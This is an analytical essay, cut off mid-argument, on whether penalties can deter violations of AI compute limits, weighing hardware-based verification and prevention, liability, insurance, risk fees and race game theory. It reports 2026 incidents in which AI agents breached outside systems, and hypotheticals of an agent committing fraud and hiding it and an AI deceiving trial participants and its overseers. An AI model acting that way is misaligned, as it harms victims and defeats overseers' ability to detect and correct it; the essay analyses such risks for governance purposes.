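# Technical assurance of compliance with AI rules: why penalties after the fact may not be enough

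## Punishing a violation and preventing one

In May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He then imagined Americans living under AI controlled by China (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, The New York Times, 2025).

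The problem is how to make a rule about AI hold among parties who do not trust one another. Most rules hold because someone punishes those who break them. Some researchers think that punishment will not be enough for the most dangerous AI systems, and that rival governments will accept limits only with technical assurance. Technical assurance means evidence or mechanisms that let each government confirm, without relying on trust, that the others are keeping a rule or that none of them can break it alone.

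In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue that AI might do harm on such a scale that penalties afterwards would be pointless, so a regime would have to "prevent, and not just deter, rule violations". Ammann is not a neutral party, since she helped to design hardware for this purpose.

### Four ways of holding an actor to a rule

Take a rule that nobody may spend more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on training a single AI model. (The figure is only for illustration.) Training is the stage at which developers adjust a model's internal numbers by running it over a huge body of data, and anyone who knows the hardware can work out the total:

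operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

In practice, Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A laboratory with 100,000 of them would reach the cap on day 29. If it continued in secret until day 87, it would have used three times the computation the rule allows. Ways of enforcing the cap differ in who acts and on what day.

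The weakest approach is to penalize someone after they have broken the rule or done harm, through a fine, damages award, prosecution or sanction. A regulator, a court or a foreign government imposes the penalty, probably months or years after day 87, when the laboratory has its model. Any benefit comes on day 1, when the prospect of a penalty makes the laboratory reconsider. Vance has since taken a position that fits this approach best. In October 2026, he told NBC News that developers, not the state, should bear the main responsibility for AI's consequences, and that too much regulation might shield them from it (Vedomosti, *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026).

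Inspection can detect a violation earlier, though not always early enough. Inspectors visit the data centre and compare what they find with what its owner has declared. If they come every ninety days, and last came just before day 1, they return three days after the run has finished. They may still catch the laboratory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) groups the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. One group is audits, in which auditors might rerun a declared piece of training to check that the declaration was true. But a visit alone reveals very little. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative add that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing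 about its computations without special tools.

Verification means checking whether another party keeps an agreed rule. If it is quick enough, rival governments learn of a violation while it is still going on and have time to respond. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include tamper-proof cameras, resident inspectors and devices that measure a site's power use and network traffic. If these expose the laboratory on day 35, its rivals have 52 days to demand a halt, cut off supplies of chips, restart their own training or threaten something worse. Nothing physically stops the run, so it ends early only if the laboratory's government would rather give up the model than face the rivals' response. The response window is the time rivals have to act before the violator's advantage becomes decisive. It depends on hardware as well as diplomacy, since the same laboratory would reach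 the cap in about three days if it had a million chips.

With technical prevention, nobody has to notice the violation, because the hardware itself halts the run on day 29. People acted much earlier, when they agreed on the rule and had engineers build it into the chips. In the design that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe, a secure processor called a guarantee processor sits next to the AI chip, monitors what goes in and out, and blocks a computation that belongs to an oversized training run. It could also block a developer from continuing training before passing a required safety test. If someone tampers with the device, it disables the chip.

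A cruder way to prevent a violation is to shut down the whole building. Koopmanschap and Barten count complete shutdown as the last resort that makes control of a monitored site reliable, because an operator can cut the power to every chip from one point. However, they considered only technical feasibility, not sovereignty. A shutdown switch in China would give the United States limited assurance if Chinese officials could turn the power back on.

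### Why the rules are about compute

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Governments worry about what a model can do, and the number of operations used to train it is an imperfect guide to that, so limiting compute is an indirect form of control. But algorithms and data sets are harder to control, because anyone who holds one can copy it in moments. Chips are physical objects that outsiders can count. Compute also matters a great deal to AI development, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it the most important ingredient for developing frontier models.

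AI chips also come from very few firms. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors would therefore have only a handful of factories to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips because the plant would have to be too large and complex.

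Chips already in the world are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. At least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner, and the secret run in the example needs 100,000. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

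Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site would take about 290 days to reach the compute cap in the example, so a patient violator could reach it while staying near the limit of what satellites can detect. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less compute, governments would have to lower the cap, and violators would have more places to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

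### The argument, step by step

The case for technical assurance has six steps.

1. Some of the harm that advanced AI could do is irreversible.
2. Penalties after the fact deter such harm only weakly.
3. No court can compel a great power to keep a rule, or to pay for breaking it.
4. A country that restrains itself alone bears a cost, because its rivals carry on.
5. So an agreement on limits needs mutual assurance: each party must be confident that the others are keeping to it.
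6. Because the parties do not trust one another, that assurance must be technical.

The claim about irreversible harm is a forecast. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse base it on a 2024 article in *Science*, in which a large group of experts warned that misuse of AI, or loss of control over it, could cause cyber, nuclear or biological calamities. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds the possibility that one state gains a permanent military advantage, and says that nobody knows how likely any of this is. The argument holds despite that uncertainty, provided the chance is not negligible. How well penalties deter depends on their size and probability, and both count for less if the harm exceeds anything the violator could pay or leaves nobody able to collect.

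If the argument stopped there, it would support prevention but not special hardware. A government can prevent things by law. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed in June 2026 that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk, and that the American government have the power to block a model's release if it finds the risks unacceptable. He compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Such a law can work because American laboratories answer to an American government. (It would also bite at release, so the laboratory in the example would get through all 87 days of training first.)

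No government has that kind of authority over the United States or China. The International Court of Justice can rule against a state, but a state that wants the judgment enforced has to go to the United Nations Security Council, where both countries hold a veto. The United States used its veto in 1986, after the court ruled against it for supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. Rivals can still penalize a great power for breaking a rule by imposing sanctions, withholding technology or threatening force. But they have to find out about the violation and be willing to accept the losses and risks of responding.

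Vance's answer to Douthat shows that someone who would help make the decision worries about the disadvantage of holding back alone. Anthropic reasons similarly when it urges the United States and its allies not to squander their lead in compute and so make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. On agreements, the Oxford Martin researchers conclude that countries may refuse to put rules on their own companies unless they can see that their rivals are doing the same. Game theorists would call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

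Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, have already drafted a detailed agreement of this kind, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is central to it because the parties lack trust. Governments have agreed to far less. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, the American treasury secretary said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, and without a text there is nothing to verify.

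Governments would need mutual assurance before they accepted limits, but they might have it and still decline. In 2025 Vance gave China as his reason for doubt. When he rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026, he was calling the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). In October he compared the mood around AI to the panic over COVID-19. Even perfect knowledge of what Chinese laboratories were doing would not answer these later objections.

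The last of the six steps is the weakest, because distrust creates a need for evidence but the evidence need not come from a machine. Koopmanschap and Barten include whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary espionage among the measures they catalogue. Secrecy is a better reason to insist on technical means. A state that admits inspectors has to worry that they will remember what they see and pass it on. Harack points out that both sides can examine a piece of checking software down to the last byte beforehand, and can design it to report only whether the rule was kept. Technical tools are therefore attractive, and perhaps indispensable for the most sensitive sites, but human sources remain useful.

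### What it means that no one can break the rules alone

Advocates of technical assurance often describe the goal as ensuring that no actor can unilaterally violate the rules. In the weaker sense, this means that others would detect a violation in time to respond, so nobody could expect to gain from one. Fast verification is enough to achieve that. In the stronger sense, it means that nobody could carry out a violation at all, which requires technical prevention.

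Much of the disagreement about technical assurance depends on which of these readings a writer means, and writers do not always keep to one. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse start with the weak reading, defining assurance mechanisms as processes that let parties verify compliance, but they ask for the strong one when they later set out the features of a good regime. Harack stays closer to the weak reading. He wants robust evidence of compliance "so that no one can secretly violate the rules to gain competitive advantage", which leaves room for an open violation that the other parties would have to deal with.

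The two readings can fail independently. The strong reading fails if engineers cannot build a chip that withstands a determined state, and the weak reading fails if Washington would not confront Beijing over a data centre. The weak reading also needs violations to be discovered promptly, with enough time left for a response that the violator fears. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause frontier AI and finds that the time to respond shrinks if the parties keep adding chips during the pause, because a secret project can then reach the frozen frontier sooner. In one worked example, the model supports cooperation only through month 18.9.

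The strong reading avoids that time pressure, but only for chips that have the mechanism, and only as long as it works. Today's nearest equivalent is confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets a computer work on data without revealing it. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for checking commercial models. Its makers did not design it to resist a great power, though, and he warns that it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. He expects a more robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is more pessimistic about the present. He told Liron Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the United States does not yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China has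 stopped. If he is right, even the weak reading is not yet achievable.

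## Why penalties deter poorly when the harm cannot be undone

If nobody can yet verify that China has stopped, governments have a good reason to fall back on the older method, which is to pass a rule and punish whoever breaks it. Economists have a simple account of when that works. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better out of it than out of anything else they could do with their time and money. Suppose an offence brings a gain G, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment costs the offender f. Someone who cares only about the average outcome obeys the rule when

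p × f > G

Becker's own version also covers people who enjoy or dislike risk. He wrote that a government that wanted only deterrence could raise the probability of conviction, p, close to 1 and set the punishment, f, above the offender's gain, which would reduce crime almost as far as the government liked. Governments stop short of this because police, courts and prisons cost money.

Since only the product of p and f matters in the simple version, a thrifty government can catch fewer offenders and punish each of them harder. A 1% chance of a $100 million fine deters as well as a certain fine of $1 million, and it takes far fewer inspectors. Becker thought this might explain why some countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them severely. The evidence he cites on seven American felonies suggests that it is a poor bargain, because offenders usually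 responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. (Whether the board of an AI company resembles a car thief in this respect is anyone's guess.)

To keep deterring an AI company, the penalty must grow as the chance of conviction shrinks, but a company cannot lose more than it has.

### A violation that pays

Imagine a firm worth $500 billion that can gain $10 billion by breaking an AI rule, with a 1% chance that the violation causes $10 trillion in harm. These numbers are invented, but harm on that scale is not absurd. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Gil Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose also that if the harm occurs, the courts always identify the firm and order it to pay.

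- Expected harm: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion
- Expected liability: 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion
- Gain from the violation: $10 billion

The firm comes out $5 billion ahead on average, while everyone else bears $95 billion of expected harm. Raising the court's award from $10 trillion to $50 trillion would make no difference, because the firm would still lose only $500 billion. The expected penalty would exceed the gain only if the firm were worth more than $1 trillion. A company as large as Alphabet or Microsoft is worth more than that, so liability might restrain it from this particular violation, although it would still bear only a fraction of the harm.

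Lawyers call a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as if it were $30,000. Its other example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

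Shavell's model shows how much too little. Let x be what the firm spends on care, q(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + q(x) × L

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. But if its assets, y, are smaller than the harm, L, and it cares only about its average costs, it will minimise x + q(x) × y. The firm in the example therefore takes precautions suited to a $500 billion accident, although the accident it might cause is twenty times as large. Shavell shows that if its assets were small enough, it would take no care at all.

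A negligence rule does better here because a firm pays only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose a precaution costs $4.8 billion and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the firm's expected bill from $5 billion to $0.5 billion. That saves $4.5 billion, less than the precaution costs, so the firm does not take it. Under negligence, the precaution removes the whole $5 billion, so the firm takes it. More generally, negligence produces the right level of care in some firms that are too poor for strict liability to do so.

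Under a negligence rule, however, a court has to know what level of care is right. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether the company followed well-established safety practices. They would probably not ask whether anyone should have built the system at all, given how little people know about making such systems safe. Weil therefore prefers strict liability, which holds the firm responsible for the decision to build as well as for how carefully it built. On Shavell's analysis, though, strict liability loses more of its deterrent effect than negligence does when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay.

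Insurance is the usual remedy, but a firm that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy it. If a person with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses that would otherwise fall on others. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. That works if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. If they cannot, Shavell finds that compulsory full cover makes matters worse, because a fully insured firm with a fixed premium has no financial reason to take care.

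Governments can also require a firm to hold a minimum amount of assets before it does anything dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may undesirably exclude some parties. A requirement that covered the $10 trillion harm in the example would exclude every AI developer, because none has that much. Insurance would not cover the harm either. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, a thousandth of the harm in the example.

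Shavell also includes prison and direct regulation among the options. The threat of prison may still deter executives whose company has nothing more to lose. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that the choice between regulation and liability should depend on whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run. For advanced AI, these factors don't all favor the same approach. Developers know far more about their systems than officials do, which favors liability. But they could not pay for a catastrophe and might never be sued over one, which favors regulation.

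### Out of a court's reach

The discussion so far has assumed that a court is still working. Weil describes some harms as practically non-compensable, because nobody could bring the lawsuit or collect the money. These include human extinction and any disaster bad enough to stop the legal system from functioning. The expected penalty in those cases is zero, whatever penalty the statute sets. Weil grants that executives have some reason for caution, since they would die with everyone else. But they have that reason without any law, and it reflects the value they put on their own lives rather than on eight billion others. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, observes that governments are judgment-proof too when the risk is existential, so the state cannot serve as insurer of last resort.

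Developers can also escape liability for smaller disasters. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a victim has to show a causal chain from the developer's conduct to the injury. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider enormous liability unfair. The $5 billion of expected liability in the example is therefore an upper limit.

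Delay can also weaken deterrence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years, and sometimes decades, can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. This matters little to a firm that expects to be in roughly the same position by then, but a great deal to one that expects its model to change its position completely. If the firm thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be too powerful or too useful to punish by the time of the judgment, its expected liability drops from $5 billion to $2 billion.

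A firm can become "too useful to punish" in realistic circumstances. Trout remarks that governments cannot credibly promise never to bail out a critical industry. Gil Friedman wants AI firms to pay for one another's catastrophes, yet he suggests that it might be better to keep the firm responsible in business if, for example, it is close to a major safety breakthrough. That may well be sensible after the event, but firms can anticipate this exception, and the further ahead a firm gets, the more leniency it can expect.

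A government that breaks a rule is harder still to penalise. National liability law struggles even with companies once a case crosses a border. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not go through with the claim, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear such a case and which country's law should apply. Weil imagines a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's civil judgments, but admits that it may not be feasible. He also concedes that liability starts to break down if governments nationalise AI. A state that had decided to train a forbidden model would be very unlikely to let a foreign jury's award bankrupt the project.

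In all these cases, somebody chooses to break the rule. But an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own, might break one without anybody choosing to. In Weil's illustration, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent commits fraud and identity theft and hides it. The user didn't want this and couldn't have prevented it with reasonable care. According to Weil, current Rhode Island law would require the victims to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, and such a precaution may not exist.

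A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, SB 358, would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would have been a civil wrong had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. This would close the legal gap, but its effect on deterrence is less clear. The agent does not weigh the penalty, so the threat of liability has to influence the developer's earlier decisions about what to train, test and release. That threat can persuade a developer to wait, but it cannot supply the knowledge needed to make the system safe. Weil (2024) says in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

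### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Weil thinks the law can overcome most of this problem. He proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, for cases where an AI system did limited harm but could easily have done far more. The firm would still exist and have money when it had to pay for the catastrophe it risked.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury concludes that deploying this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000 in compensation.

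For the firm worth $500 billion, the same method gives punitive damages of $100 billion, which it could pay. Whether they deter the firm depends on how often the violation leads to a near miss. If the chance of one is 10%, the firm expects to pay $10 billion in punitive damages on top of the $5 billion it already faced, and the violation is no longer profitable. If the chance is 2%, the firm expects to pay $7 billion altogether and goes ahead. A jury could award more to make up for the violations that don't lead to a near miss. But to charge the firm for the whole $100 billion of expected harm when a near miss has a 10% chance, the jury would have to award $1 trillion, which is twice what the firm is worth, so the firm would again be judgment-proof.

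Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if warning shots are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways of preventing small failures do little to prevent large ones, but he sees no strong reason to expect either. The scheme also faces legal obstacles, because American courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages and are reluctant to let those damages reach a high multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, the multiple is 200. A legislature could change both rules before any case arose. Weil stresses that companies base their decisions on the liability they expect, so slow courts matter less if the statute is clear.

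Trout doubts that the threat would be clear to firms even then. He argues that courts' estimates would vary widely from case to case, and that firms might find it safer to invest in powerful legal teams than in safety. Weil answers that every policy against AI risk needs some estimate of that risk, that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed, and that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are not consistently wrong in one direction. Juries seem better placed than a regulator who has to guess in advance, but they may find it hard to tell a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.02% chance, when the difference in damages is $1.8 billion.

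Gil Friedman instead proposes that if a catastrophe cost more than the responsible firm could pay, the other frontier AI firms should have to cover the excess. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. He takes the idea from American state funds that make insurers cover a failed insurer's obligations.

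Suppose there are five firms, each worth $500 billion. Together they could cover $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the harm in the example. The firm tempted to break the rule has the same incentive as before, since it still cannot lose more than $500 billion. But the other four now face a combined expected loss of 1% × $2 trillion, or $20 billion, from a violation that brings them nothing, so stopping it would be worth a lot to them.

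The standard objection to the scheme is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others share the cost. Gil Friedman replies that the other firms would owe nothing until the responsible firm had exhausted its own money, and that moral hazard already exists, with the public bearing the cost instead of the industry. His reply is persuasive on this point, but a bigger difficulty is that the scheme relies on competitors to police one another, which they can do only if they can find out what is going on in one another's laboratories. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would also have little effect if courts rarely held the responsible firm liable.

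Trout proposes pricing the risk through government fees instead of through the courts. A developer would have to pay a fee for every training run above a threshold of effective compute, which is the number of operations adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. The fee would reflect the risk of disaster, and in return the government would indemnify the developer. Nuclear power provides a crude precedent. American officials based the fees on a plant's maximum output, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more safely.

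Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. He would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, people do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to be honest too. Because developers have a motive to give low estimates, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. Collusion would still be a danger, and he acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

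The fee would depend heavily on the experts' risk estimates. At a 1% chance of the $10 trillion disaster, the fee is $100 billion and the firm will not train the model unless it can reduce the risk. At 0.1%, the fee is $10 billion and the firm roughly breaks even. Experts disagree by that much and more. In a 2023 survey that Gil Friedman cites, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, while a tenth of respondents gave 25% or higher.

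Still, the fee has a large advantage over damages, because the developer pays it before training, without a disaster or lawsuit having to happen first. But the fee works only if somebody knows about the training run, so a laboratory that trains a model in secret does not pay it.

Advocates of technical assurance tend to underrate these schemes. Within one country, combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and risk-based fees could make firms considerably more careful, and officials would not need to know in advance which precautions work. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to, but they want both. However, each scheme needs a government that can collect money from the developer, and Weil himself says that tort liability alone does not solve international coordination.

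### Punishing the conduct instead of the harm

Regulators can penalize violations before they cause harm, just as a speeding driver is fined whether or not he hits anyone. This is a simpler and better reply to the whole argument than any of these schemes. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish damages, which a court awards after someone has been injured, from penalties for breaking a safety rule, which a regulator can impose as soon as it learns of the violation.

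If the penalty depends on the conduct rather than the harm, p is the chance that someone discovers the violation. This could be far higher than the chance of a catastrophe, 1% in the example, which is the upper limit on p when the penalty depends on the harm. If a government were prepared to take everything the firm has, a 2% chance of discovery would be enough for the expected penalty to match the $10 billion gain. At a 50% chance, a fine of just over $20 billion would be enough to outweigh the gain. The government also wouldn't have to prove what caused a disaster, and it could collect the fine before a catastrophe that might leave nobody to enforce it.

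Actual fines are much smaller. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the firm in the example has a turnover of $50 billion, its maximum fine is $1.5 billion. That is 15% of its gain, so the firm would still profit from breaking the rule even if it were certain to pay the fine.

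The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which may be the more serious threat. If a fifth of the firm's sales are in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it $10 billion in revenue, though it would lose less in profit. The threat would matter less to a firm that wanted the model for its own research and never meant to sell it in Europe, and hardly at all to a foreign government's laboratory.

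If the regulator finds out early enough to stop the violation, the firm loses the gain and also pays the fine. The table shows the firm's average profit from breaking the rule, assuming a gain of $10 billion and a fine of $1.5 billion.

| Chance of discovery | Discovery after the gain is secure | Discovery in time to stop the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$9.25 billion | +$4.25 billion |
| 90% | +$8.65 billion | −$0.35 billion |

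In the bottom right-hand corner, a fine that looked too small is enough to deter the firm. The firm has a 10% chance of keeping $10 billion and a 90% chance of paying $1.5 billion and gaining nothing. Early and very likely discovery removes most of the expected gain, so the penalty only has to outweigh what remains. Very large fines may not make up for poor detection because, as Becker notes, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe.

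At least for firms, penalties fail badly when they depend on harm that nobody can undo or pay for. Penalties for the conduct itself can still work if authorities usually find violations and find them quickly.

### How quickly people noticed in 2026

Four incidents in 2026, in which AI systems went beyond what their developers intended, give some idea of how long this takes.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Disclosure |
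|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's technical report on 26 August |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September, to the Australian government |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | By September | Confirmation in September |

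The Hugging Face attack came to light the fastest. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, made the attack public five days after it began. OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents had probably been responsible. The Australian government learned of the incident at the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, after 84 days. Anthropic disclosed its models' breaches of three organisations at least three months after the earliest breach, and confirmation of the Gemini incident also took at least three months.

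For most of these incidents, the table gives the latest possible discovery date. The developer may have noticed sooner and taken time to investigate before telling anyone. This makes little difference to deterrence, because a regulator cannot punish a violation it has not heard about.

The secret training run described earlier passes the legal cap on day 29 and ends on day 87. If rival governments learned of the breach as fast as OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack, they would know on day 38 and have 49 days left. If they had to wait as long as the Australian government did, they would find out on day 113, when the laboratory would already have had its model for 26 days. A fine could still follow, but the firm would be in the middle column of the table of profits, where breaking the rule is very profitable.

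The comparison is loose, because these were accidents at firms that mostly reported them, and none was a treaty violation. A developer that broke a rule on purpose would try to hide it, which suggests longer delays. But a large illegal training run would occupy a building full of chips for months, and inspectors and intelligence agencies would be looking for it, so in some ways it should be easier to find than a brief intrusion into a computer system.

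The incidents also give Weil some support. He worried in 2024 that his scheme would fail if warning shots were rare, but several incidents within a few months of 2026 might count as warning shots. A court would still have to find that someone had suffered harm and then estimate how much worse the harm could have been. Lawyers could start from what OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own systems' actions. A government that had trained a forbidden model to get ahead of a rival would have strong reason to publish nothing.

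## Why rivals race when both would prefer restraint

A government might train a forbidden model even though it would rather that no country had one. If it thinks its rival is training one anyway, holding back only ensures that the rival gets there first. Game theorists have two standard models of this situation, and good evidence about the rival is enough to solve the problem in only one of them.

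### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two countries have agreed to hold back, and each privately decides whether to keep the agreement or race. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row, and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

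If its rival holds back, a country gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back too. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore races regardless of what it expects the other to do, and each gets 2 when both could have had 4 by holding back.

Suppose the payoff for racing alone is 3 instead of 5, perhaps because a country that races is likely to lose control of what it builds.

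| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country that expects its rival to race should still race, since 2 is better than 0. But a country that expects restraint should hold back, since 4 is better than 3. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the average payoffs are:

- Hold back: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

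Holding back is better when 4p > p + 2, or when p is above two thirds. A government that is 70% sure its rival will hold back expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it holds back. At 60%, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. The rival makes the same calculation, so each government also has to worry about whether the other trusts it.

In the assurance game, if inspectors can raise each government's confidence that the other will comply from 60% to 70%, both will keep the agreement without any threat of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government with proof that its rival is holding back still gains by racing, which would earn it 5 points. Somebody has to make violations impossible, or make them unprofitable by ensuring an average penalty of more than one point per violation.

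### Where catastrophe enters the sum

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, sets out a model that can produce either game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for people on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In the model, two countries each choose between developing AGI carefully and accelerating. The first to develop it receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

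Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. A country's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

Accelerating improves a country's expected prize by 24 whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival, it also creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so it pays only if c is below 24. Against an accelerating rival, the danger is there anyway, and a country should accelerate however large c is. In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

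(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and an assurance game when c is the larger. If c is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage, a 10% chance is enough to change the game here when the catastrophe would be more than 2.4 times as bad as winning is good. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

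In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) arrive at a prisoner's dilemma by leaving c out of their account of the race. They measure a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the intensity of the rivalry. Safety work slows capability down, so each country cuts that work to the minimum. They omit c because they see defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and AI that pursues the wrong aims as a later one.

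Governments may well think like that. But the formula gives catastrophe no weight, so it cannot show that racing makes sense for a government that fears one. It also doesn't always produce a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing raises a country's capability from 5 to 10. If ψ is 1.5, each country scores −2.5 when both hold back and −5 when both race, so both would prefer restraint. If ψ is 0.5, each scores 2.5 when both hold back and 5 when both race, so neither has any reason to want an agreement.

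### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The commentator Hunter Ash has made the popular version of the argument that rivals building AGI face a prisoner's dilemma. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and it can fire back if attacked. With AGI, he argues, building and firing are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that mutual restraint would work only if the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%".

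*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes that figure. Let W be the value of winning, D the badness of a catastrophe and q its probability, and count the outcome in which nobody builds as zero. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD on average. That is negative once q exceeds

W / (W + D)

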